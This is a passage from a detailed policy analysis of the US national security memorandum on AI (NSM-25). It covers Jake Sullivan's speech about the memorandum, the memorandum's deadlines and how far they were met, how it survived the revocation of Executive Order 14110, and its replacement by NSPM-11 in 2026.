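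The argument is weaker for expensive projects that depend on growth. Sullivan warned that the United States risked falling behind unless it quickly added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power to the grid (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). If AI had stalled soon after the speech, much of the capacity that companies built to train larger models might have gone unused or served other customers. In the memorandum, the White House leaned further toward the growth scenario than Sullivan did, writing that the causes of recent progress showed "little sign of abating."

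Sullivan still held this view after leaving office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded in the summer of 2025, he said transformative AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility that policy had to take seriously, but not a certainty. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply within a few years, and had called people to ask how plausible it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, while others were less convinced.

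Sullivan later examined the costs of planning for several futures in more detail in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026). The essay describes eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman conceded that some policies that make sense in one world may be counterproductive in another. If progress is limited and uneven, for example, there is less reason to spend without limit on the frontier and more reason to spread existing systems. But they listed energy and computing power among the priorities that would hold in most of the eight worlds, which is a better defense of the power buildout than Sullivan gave in 2024.

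### The warning about slow deployment

Sullivan warned mainly that the United States could have the best AI and still fall behind. Rivals might deploy their systems faster and use them against American forces and allies, and AI could erode advantages the country had built over decades in space and undersea operations. He compared this to a team with the best players that loses "because we didn't put it on the field." FedScoop drew on this part of the speech for its headline, *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*.

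Sullivan offered little evidence that this was already happening. He did not name a rival's system that was ahead of its American counterpart or say how far behind the agencies were. Scharre's estimate that the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector was more specific, but it compared the Pentagon with American companies, not with China's military. Some of the relevant evidence is presumably secret.

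Sullivan was blunter on The Cognitive Revolution, where he said the US government had been "behind the curve" in adopting AI for national security when the memorandum came out and was still behind more than six months after he left office. He blamed culture, bureaucracy and institutional obstacles. The host, Nathan Labenz, said he had heard that White House staff were running AI research queries at home, memorizing the results and bringing them back to the office. Sullivan conceded a disconnect between leading on AI and not using it.

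### The three lines of effort

The rest of the speech followed the memorandum's three objectives. Under the first, securing American leadership, Sullivan covered foreign talent, chips, electricity and espionage, then asked Congress for measures the president could not order by memorandum. He wanted it to give more green cards to science and engineering graduates and to fund the research programs it had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He said federal funding for civilian research had fallen significantly that fiscal year, while China was increasing its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year.

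The second line of effort was using AI for national security. Sullivan wanted agencies to start using the most advanced systems just after companies developed them, as many private businesses did. He expected that agencies would have to change how they worked with "non-traditional vendors" such as AI laboratories and cloud providers. He also wanted agencies to share computing resources, because general-purpose models cost much more to train and run than older, specialized tools.

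The third was international partnerships. Sullivan cited a code of conduct agreed with the other G7 countries, the political declaration on military AI, and a United Nations resolution on AI that passed unanimously with China as a co-sponsor. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. He described the meeting as candid and constructive, but said it had not reduced American concern about China's use of AI for repression and misinformation.

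On a White House call the previous evening, an official had described a different set of three principles, with governance third. The table compares the versions.

| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed memorandum | Lead the development of safe AI | Use powerful AI, with safeguards | Build international AI governance |
| Press call | Lead the development of safe AI and build international governance | Use the most advanced AI, with safeguards | Set rules for agencies' own use |
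| Speech | Secure American leadership | Use AI, with safeguards | Strengthen international partnerships |

Sullivan's speech matched the memorandum more closely than the version given on the call. The difference was probably a choice about presentation rather than a policy dispute, since another official on the same call had already outlined the speech correctly, with partnerships last. Still, the call's version gave reporters the impression that rules for the agencies were one of the memorandum's three main parts, whereas Sullivan described them to the officers as one element of using AI well.

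### Speed and the mandate to manage risk

The purpose stated in Section 4.8 was "managing AI's security risks," but Sullivan spent far more of the speech on the risk of moving too slowly. He closed by asking the audience to adopt AI "to advance our national security and to do it fast." He described the Framework's commitments in general terms, such as accountability and human oversight, and did not name any prohibited uses. He also did not mention autonomous weapons or AI that helps select targets, although a reporter had asked about both the night before.

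This change of emphasis was consistent with the mandate. Section 4.8 had also required guidance on adopting AI, and in the signed memorandum the White House called for "responsible speed." The audience partly explains the change, because officers who would soon be running programs and commands could do more about slow adoption than about risks such as a company's model helping someone build a biological weapon.

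By the time of the speech, officials were presenting risk management largely as a way to speed up work on AI. Buchanan's comments that December suggest that this emphasis was not limited to one audience. In the CSIS transcript, he called the memorandum probably the clearest statement of the administration's "vision for how we can accelerate this technology." A person who had read only Section 4.8 in October 2023 would not have expected that description.

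### The claim that safeguards speed adoption

Sullivan gave two reasons why responsible AI was in the country's own interest. The first was that the United States could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems. The second, which he called "a little bit counterintuitive," was that security and trustworthiness would help agencies move faster, because "uncertainty breeds caution."

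One of the officials on the White House call had made the same point about unclear law and policy, calling the effect a paradox that the government had already observed. Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to use a language model to search messages that may include Americans' communications. If nobody has decided how the privacy rules apply, the analyst has to consult a lawyer, who consults another, and the project may stall for months. With a clear rule, the analyst could start, or at least learn early that the search isn't allowed.

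Sullivan used the railroads as his historical example, saying that early safety standards let trains run faster by increasing "certainty, confidence, and compatibility." Buchanan gave a fuller version at CSIS in December. He said early railroads had many accidents until companies and the government worked together on safety standards, after which trains went faster and accidents fell. He also cited aviation and claimed that "basically every other previous paradigm of technology" supported the argument.

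The analogy works well for some safeguards. A train with better brakes can safely go faster because it can stop sooner. Similarly, a reliable way to detect a language model's errors could let intelligence analysts use it for more important work. But many of the Framework's requirements, such as written impact assessments, are more like an inspection before departure, which delays every train a little. The inspection may still save time overall if it prevents a crash that would close the line for a week, depending on how often it finds a serious fault and how long it takes.

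Buchanan also described the standards that had helped earlier technologies as "usually non-regulatory." Railroads are a poor example, since Congress passed a law in 1893 requiring them to use air brakes and automatic couplers. The history supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones, so it is a better argument for the Framework, which was binding on agencies, than for the AI Safety Institute's voluntary tests of companies' models.

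Neither man offered data on AI. The official on the call referred to experience inside the government but did not name a delayed project or say how common the problem was. Better evidence would have compared how long agencies took to approve similar AI systems, and how often they later had to withdraw one, before and after they received clear rules. The administration is not known to have published such a comparison.

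The claim would look wrong if approvals took longer under the Framework and failures did not fall, or if agencies dropped useful projects because they could not complete the paperwork. Frequent waivers would also count against it. The drafters allowed a Chief AI Officer to waive a minimum practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations, so they evidently expected safeguards to slow agencies down in some cases.

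Sullivan's later comments support only part of the claim. Clear rules can reduce the legal difficulties with classified networks that he described in 2025, but not the cultural and bureaucratic obstacles. New assessments and governance boards could make the bureaucratic obstacles worse. In the 2026 essay that Kritik Bakis republished, he and Feldman acknowledged that people often see risk management as a constraint "because it can slow deployment and limit experimentation." They defended it as a source of stability and legitimacy. That position is easier to hold because it does not require safeguards to save time.

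### The "first-ever strategy"

Sullivan called the memorandum a "first-ever strategy" without mentioning three earlier documents that make the description debatable.

The Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy had a very similar title, *Harnessing AI to Advance Our Security and Prosperity*. The department adopted it that summer and later declassified its key elements in a 17-page summary, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*. The strategy directed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster by finding suitable uses, testing them quickly and expanding the ones that worked. A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would lead the effort. The Pentagon also promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety" and to fund research on testing AI systems and making their outputs easier to explain.

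The 2018 strategy had even included a similar warning, that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people." Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted how starkly the strategy described the threat from China. But the strategy covered only the Defense Department, so it did not apply to the CIA, the State Department or the FBI. Its published summary also set out aims for ethics and safety without specifying practices that a program had to follow.

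President Trump had signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019), on American leadership in AI, the day before the Pentagon released its summary. The order applied across the government and described its program, the American AI Initiative, as a "coordinated Federal Government strategy." National security was one of its stated goals, but most of its instructions concerned research budgets, access to government data and computing power, technical standards, education and the regulation of private AI. It had no instructions on how the military or the intelligence agencies should use AI or what safeguards they should apply.

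The 2019 order also cites a national security presidential memorandum of the same date, on protecting the American advantage in AI and related technologies. Under the two documents, the National Security Advisor had 120 days to organize an action plan against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries." The plan could be classified in full or in part. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024) called the 2024 memorandum the first national security memorandum on AI. That is literally true because Trump's directives had a slightly different name, but Trump had already issued a national security directive on the subject. As far as the order describes it, the 2019 directive was about protecting American technology from rivals, not agencies' own use of AI.

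The closest precedent in scope was the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, from March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners presented the report as a national strategy covering military and intelligence use, talent, chips, alliances, and civil liberties. They urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, but no agency had to follow their recommendations unless Congress or the president acted on them.

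Sullivan's description is therefore accurate in a narrow sense. NSM-25 appears to be the first directive in which a president told the national security agencies as a group both to adopt AI and to apply a common set of safeguards. Most of the individual ideas had appeared before, but the combination and its legal force were new.

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, welcomed the memorandum, telling FedScoop that he was "heartened" by the administration's recognition of what AI meant for security and democracy. But he also urged the administration to work with Congress on a "clearer strategy" for engaging companies on security risks to AI systems and their supply chains.

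### The preview of rules on spreading AI abroad

Near the end of the speech, Sullivan previewed a separate policy on "AI diffusion," meaning the spread of AI to other countries. He said it had come out of a year of discussions in the White House Situation Room and with allies and companies, and that it would complement the memorandum. The details would follow later, but he listed four subjects:

- exports of the most advanced chips, which developers need for frontier models;
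- broad access to less advanced computing power, for uses such as health care and agriculture;
- partnerships between American AI companies and other countries;
- safety and security standards for those partnerships.

The aim was to "protect and promote." If the United States sold advanced chips to everyone, some would end up in Chinese military data centers, but if it sold too few, other countries might buy their AI infrastructure from China. Sullivan warned that switching back could be expensive and difficult for them. When Allen asked about the policy at CSIS in December, Buchanan said the first concern was to keep chips from being diverted to China. He said the government would want to know where the chips were going and who was using them, and would "probably have some thoughts on the number of chips."

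The administration released the policy as an interim final rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office (CSIS, *AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries faced limits on how much advanced computing power they could import, although companies that met security standards could obtain more. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

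The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where he announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

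Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted the world to run on American AI and chips, and that he supported sales to the Gulf if buyers met strict security standards. But he wanted to limit the number of chips so that most new computing capacity, and all training of leading models, would stay in the United States. He feared that the country would otherwise replace its old dependence on Middle Eastern oil with a dependence on Middle Eastern computing. Both administrations wanted to spread American technology, and they disagreed mainly about how tightly to limit it.

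Rescinding the diffusion rule did not affect the memorandum. Sullivan noted in the same interview that the Trump administration had "not discarded" it.

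## Which deadlines were met and what the October signature meant for implementation

White House staff very probably met the Section 4.8 deadline of July 26, 2024. Biden signed the memorandum 90 days later. The memorandum's deadlines ran from the day he signed it, so 28 of the 30 dated tasks in the public text fell due after he left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day but left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months.

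### Submission, signature, publication and implementation

The order set a date only for submission, not for signature, publication or implementation.

| Date | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 |
| July 26, 2024 | Deadline for submitting the proposed memorandum | 270 |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs the memorandum, and the White House publishes the main text and the Framework | 360 |
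| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes the order | 448 |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump orders a review of actions taken under the order | 451 |
| April 17, 2026 | The memorandum's last dated task falls due | 900 |
| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 replaces the memorandum | 949 |

The official White House text is dated October 24, 2024. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, also gives that as the day Biden signed. The evening before, officials had told reporters that he would issue the memorandum on Thursday, October 24. The White House therefore published the memorandum on the day he signed it.

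### The evidence that staff submitted the draft on time

FedScoop's *Biden to release AI national security memo* is the best evidence of when the draft reached the president. It reports that a White House spokesperson confirmed in July 2024 that the memorandum had gone to him and said an unclassified version would follow. The deadline fell five days before the end of July, so the draft was at most five days late.

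MeriTalk reported soon after the deadline that the National Security Council had delivered the memorandum to the president "in line with" the 270-day directive. It did not name its source, which may have been the same White House press office.

*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), a White House fact sheet dated July 26, says that federal agencies reported completing all of the order's 270-day actions on schedule. The body of the fact sheet gives many examples, such as new guidelines for AI developers, but does not mention the memorandum. The claim is also about what agencies reported, whereas Section 4.8 gave its task to two White House officials. The fact sheet supports the spokesperson's statement but would be weak evidence alone.

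According to a White House readout (2024), senior staff briefed Biden on AI, including national security issues, on July 26, the day of the deadline, and he reviewed progress on the order. The readout does not mention the memorandum, but the briefing would have been a natural occasion to give it to him.

All of this evidence comes, or may come, from the White House, and no delivery record appears to be public. Still, the spokesperson's statement was specific, and nothing contradicts it. On the order's anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) repeated that agencies had completed every first-year action on schedule, "more than one hundred in all," and this time listed the memorandum among them. An October signature is consistent with that claim because the order required only a proposal by July.

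The White House published the memorandum about a month after summer ended, missing Bitar's informal target of "this summer," a phrase that the lawyers had cleared, according to Export Compliance Daily. The target suggests that the staff had not planned on a three-month wait.

### The unexplained 90 days

No official appears to have explained why Biden signed the memorandum 90 days after the deadline for submitting it. In October, FedScoop reported on the July submission and the coming release but gave no reason for the gap.

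Several explanations are plausible. The president may have asked for changes. Staff may have needed time to separate the public text from the classified annex, or to finish the Framework, which the NSC's Deputies Committee had to approve. The White House may also have wanted to release everything together with Sullivan's speech.

The citations in the signed text weakly suggest that the drafters did not rewrite it heavily in the autumn. The latest dated document cited is another national security memorandum, from April 30, 2024. The signed text orders new work on procurement and cites the budget office's earlier M-24-10 several times, but it does not cite M-24-18, the office's guidance on buying AI, which came out shortly before the signature. M-24-18 was civilian guidance, however, so the drafters may have had other reasons to leave it out. It is unknown whether Biden signed the same text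 he received in July.

### A schedule that fell mostly to the next administration

Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed the memorandum. The table groups the memorandum's dated tasks by due date. It leaves out continuing duties and any deadlines in the classified annex.

| Time allowed | Due date | Number of tasks | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | November 23, 2024 | 1 | Set up a working group on buying AI |
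| 45 days | December 8, 2024 | 1 | Form a coordination group of Chief AI Officers |
| 90 days | January 22, 2025 | 3 | Explore faster visas; review intelligence priorities; set up a committee on AI talent |
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | 4 | Develop tests for cyber and nuclear risks; write a strategy on international AI norms |
| 150 days | March 23, 2025 | 2 | Issue minimum cybersecurity guidance; study sharing AI with allies |
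| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | 10 | Test at least two frontier models; issue departments' own rules for AI in national security systems |
| 210 days | May 22, 2025 | 2 | Recommend changes to purchasing rules; plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks |
| 240 days | June 21, 2025 | 1 | Support the use of AI and high-performance computing for biosafety |
| 270 days | July 21, 2025 | 4 | Send the president the first progress reports and findings from model tests |
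| 365 days | October 24, 2025 | 1 | Report on shared AI systems |
| 540 days | April 17, 2026 | 1 | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Only the first two tasks fell due under Biden. The 90-day tasks were due two days after his term ended. The day after the signature, McKenzie wrote that most deadlines would come after Biden left and that much of the implementation would be up to his successor.

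The 90-day gap explains part of this, but the drafters' choice of deadlines mattered as much as the date of the signature. If Biden had signed on July 26, the 11 tasks due within 150 days would have fallen in his term, instead of only two. The largest group, the 180-day tasks, would still have fallen due on January 22, 2025, two days after he left office. To bring those into his term, he would have had to sign by July 24, before the draft was due.

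One of the 180-day deadlines required the heads of eight departments and offices, including the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to issue or update guidance on AI in national security systems. Any other covered agency that used AI in such systems had to do the same. This step would have turned the Framework into daily practice, because an analyst who wants to know how to test a face-matching program is more likely to consult her department's instructions than a White House document. The guidance was not due until three months into the Trump administration.

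The White House knew that the next administration might be hostile. In July 2024 the Republican Party had adopted a platform that called Executive Order 14110 "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, MeriTalk reported. With shorter deadlines, agencies would have finished more of the work before the inauguration, but the work might have been worse, since an agency cannot build a reliable classified test for nuclear risks in a few weeks. Agencies could, however, finish before their deadlines.

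### Which tasks agencies completed

The AI Safety Institute's testing is the clearest example of early completion. The memorandum gave the institute until April 22, 2025 to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Six days after the signature, the White House reported that the institute had already begun such testing under recent agreements with two leading developers. The institute and its British counterpart then published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

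That probably satisfied the requirement four months early. The memorandum had little to do with it, though, because the institute had signed the agreements before Biden signed the memorandum, and Anthropic had released its model two days before he did. The tests did not complete the institute's other two 180-day tasks, guidance for developers and methods for measuring general capabilities.

The Framework, which the memorandum ordered without setting a date, was also complete on the day of the signature.

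Most other tasks would have produced little public evidence. The working group on procurement and the coordination group were internal bodies, and the progress reports went to the president through the National Security Advisor. If an agency did not announce completing such a task, outsiders could not tell whether it had missed the deadline or kept the result private. Agencies had to publish their guidance on national security systems only "to the extent feasible and appropriate."

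Reorganizations made some tasks impossible to carry out as written. The U.S. Agency for International Development had to send the president a progress report by July 21, 2025, but by the start of that month the Trump administration had dismantled the agency and moved its remaining programs to the State Department. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which reflected the administration's turn away from "safety" as the purpose of the work. The renamed center could still write the institute's report.

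### Why revoking the order left the memorandum in force

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on January 20, 2025, including Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not cancel NSM-25, because they were separate presidential directives. The revocation ended the requirement to draft and submit a memorandum, which the staff had already met, but agencies' instructions came from NSM-25.

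Trump's order confirms this reading. Section 3(c) required the National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values." The advisor had 45 days, until March 6, to recommend which ones the president should rescind. The president would not have needed recommendations if the memoranda had lapsed.

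The revocation did disrupt some parts of the memorandum that relied on the order. NSM-25 took its basic definitions, including that of AI, from the order. Agencies could presumably still use the old wording, since a document can cite a text that is no longer in force. The talent committee had a more practical problem. It had to send a representative to a hiring task force that the order had created, but the committee was due on January 22, two days after the task force lost its legal basis.

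A second order followed on January 23. Section 5(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required the president's science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor to review immediately all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the revoked order. They had to identify any that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance." Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. Until they could finish, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

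NSM-25 was almost certainly within the scope of this review, because its first sentence states that it fulfills Section 4.8. But an agency head could only propose rescinding it, since agency heads cannot rescind a president's memorandum. If the reviewers had found a conflict, the instruction on exemptions might have encouraged agencies to use the Framework's waivers more freely. The review appears to have produced no public finding about NSM-25.

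The January 23 order treated the civilian rules differently, naming M-24-10 and M-24-18 and giving the budget office 60 days to revise them. The office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum required consistency with the budget office's rules and "any successor OMB policies," so it was now tied to civilian rules from a different administration.

On March 14, eight days after the National Security Advisor's recommendations were due, Trump revoked 18 more of Biden's actions through the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). These included two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales, but not NSM-25. Either the advisor did not recommend rescinding NSM-25 or the president did not act on the recommendation.

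The memorandum was in force for 589 days, 501 of them under Trump. Every dated task in the public text fell due before he rescinded the memorandum. Legally, agencies still had to complete the 28 tasks due during his term unless instructed otherwise.

### How much NSPM-11 replaced

Press reports differ on what happened to the memorandum in June 2026. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reported that NSPM-11 revoked "certain provisions from the Biden administration," so part of NSM-25 may have survived. The Next Web reported that NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25.

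Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance," with no exceptions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) uses the same verbs. FEDagent's summary was also imprecise about contracts. It stated that agencies "may" end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but NSPM-11 directs agencies to do so as far as the law permits, with waivers of up to a year.

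The rescission presumably covers the old classified annex, since it was part of the memorandum. The term "associated guidance" is less precise. It almost certainly includes the Framework, which existed to implement Section 4.2 of NSM-25. It may not include every policy that a department wrote for itself, because agency heads are to update their own policies under Section 3(e) of NSPM-11 after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that at least some departmental rules remained in place in the meantime.

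The common safeguards ended before their replacement was ready. On June 4, an intelligence agency that wanted to use a face-matching program to help identify terrorists had to test it in realistic conditions and check it for unequal error rates. From June 5 until the new policy appeared, no White House document required those steps, although the agency's own rules might have.

The White House said it replaced NSM-25 mainly because the memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. The first criticism probably refers to provisions such as the duty to reduce harmful bias, and whether those were ideological is a political judgment. Support for the second is hard to find in the text, which called for access to "a wide range of AI systems" and a competitive market, though agencies may still have come to depend on one supplier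 in practice.

That concern had become urgent by 2026. FEDagent linked NSPM-11 to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which had resisted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on. NSM-25 had no comparable rule.

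NSPM-11 also gives the Commerce Department no tasks, although its AI Safety Institute had been central to NSM-25. Some of the testing work moved to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, as it was under Biden, but the focus is narrower. Officials choose which models to cover based on cyber capabilities, whereas NSM-25 also provided for tests of biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

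### New deadlines and different drafters

Biden ordered a memorandum in 2023 and signed it after the drafters had finished. Trump signed before much of the detail was written and left it to later documents. The table compares the main later documents with the Section 4.8 task.

| Document or task | Lead officials | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed memorandum under Section 4.8 | National Security Advisor and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
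| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB director | 90 days | September 3, 2026 |
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of defense | 90 days | September 3, 2026 |
| New classified annex | Not named | 90 days | September 3, 2026 |
| Plan for access to advanced computing | President's science adviser and OMB director | 90 days | September 3, 2026 |
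| Faster purchasing of AI models | Secretary of defense, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | 120 days | October 3, 2026 |
| Strategy for managing AI risks and securing systems | Secretary of defense, Director of National Intelligence and NSA director | 120 days | October 3, 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of defense, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 120 days | October 3, 2026 |

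The governance policy is the closest counterpart to the safeguards that Section 4.8 required. The 2024 drafters had to write the first common rules for security agencies. The governance policy's drafters had a third of the time, but they could draw on M-25-21 and the experience of applying the Framework.

The White House also gave the new drafters more power. Section 4.8 asked only for a proposal, but NSPM-11 directs the committee and the budget office to "issue" the policy, so another unexplained wait for the president's signature could not delay it. The drawback is that the president does not have to approve the rules, and officials can presumably change them without asking him.

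NSPM-11 reverses part of the 2023 arrangement by having the budget office help write the rules for national security systems, which Biden's order had excluded from that office's guidance. The office shares the work with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets cybersecurity policy for those systems. Both must coordinate with the president's science adviser and consult the relevant intelligence agencies. The National Security Advisor has no stated role in drafting the governance policy but reviews the separate strategy on risk management before publication.

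NSM-25 required the White House to publish the Framework as far as was feasible and lawful. NSPM-11 does not require publication of the governance policy that replaces the Framework, so officials could meet the September deadline without making the policy public.
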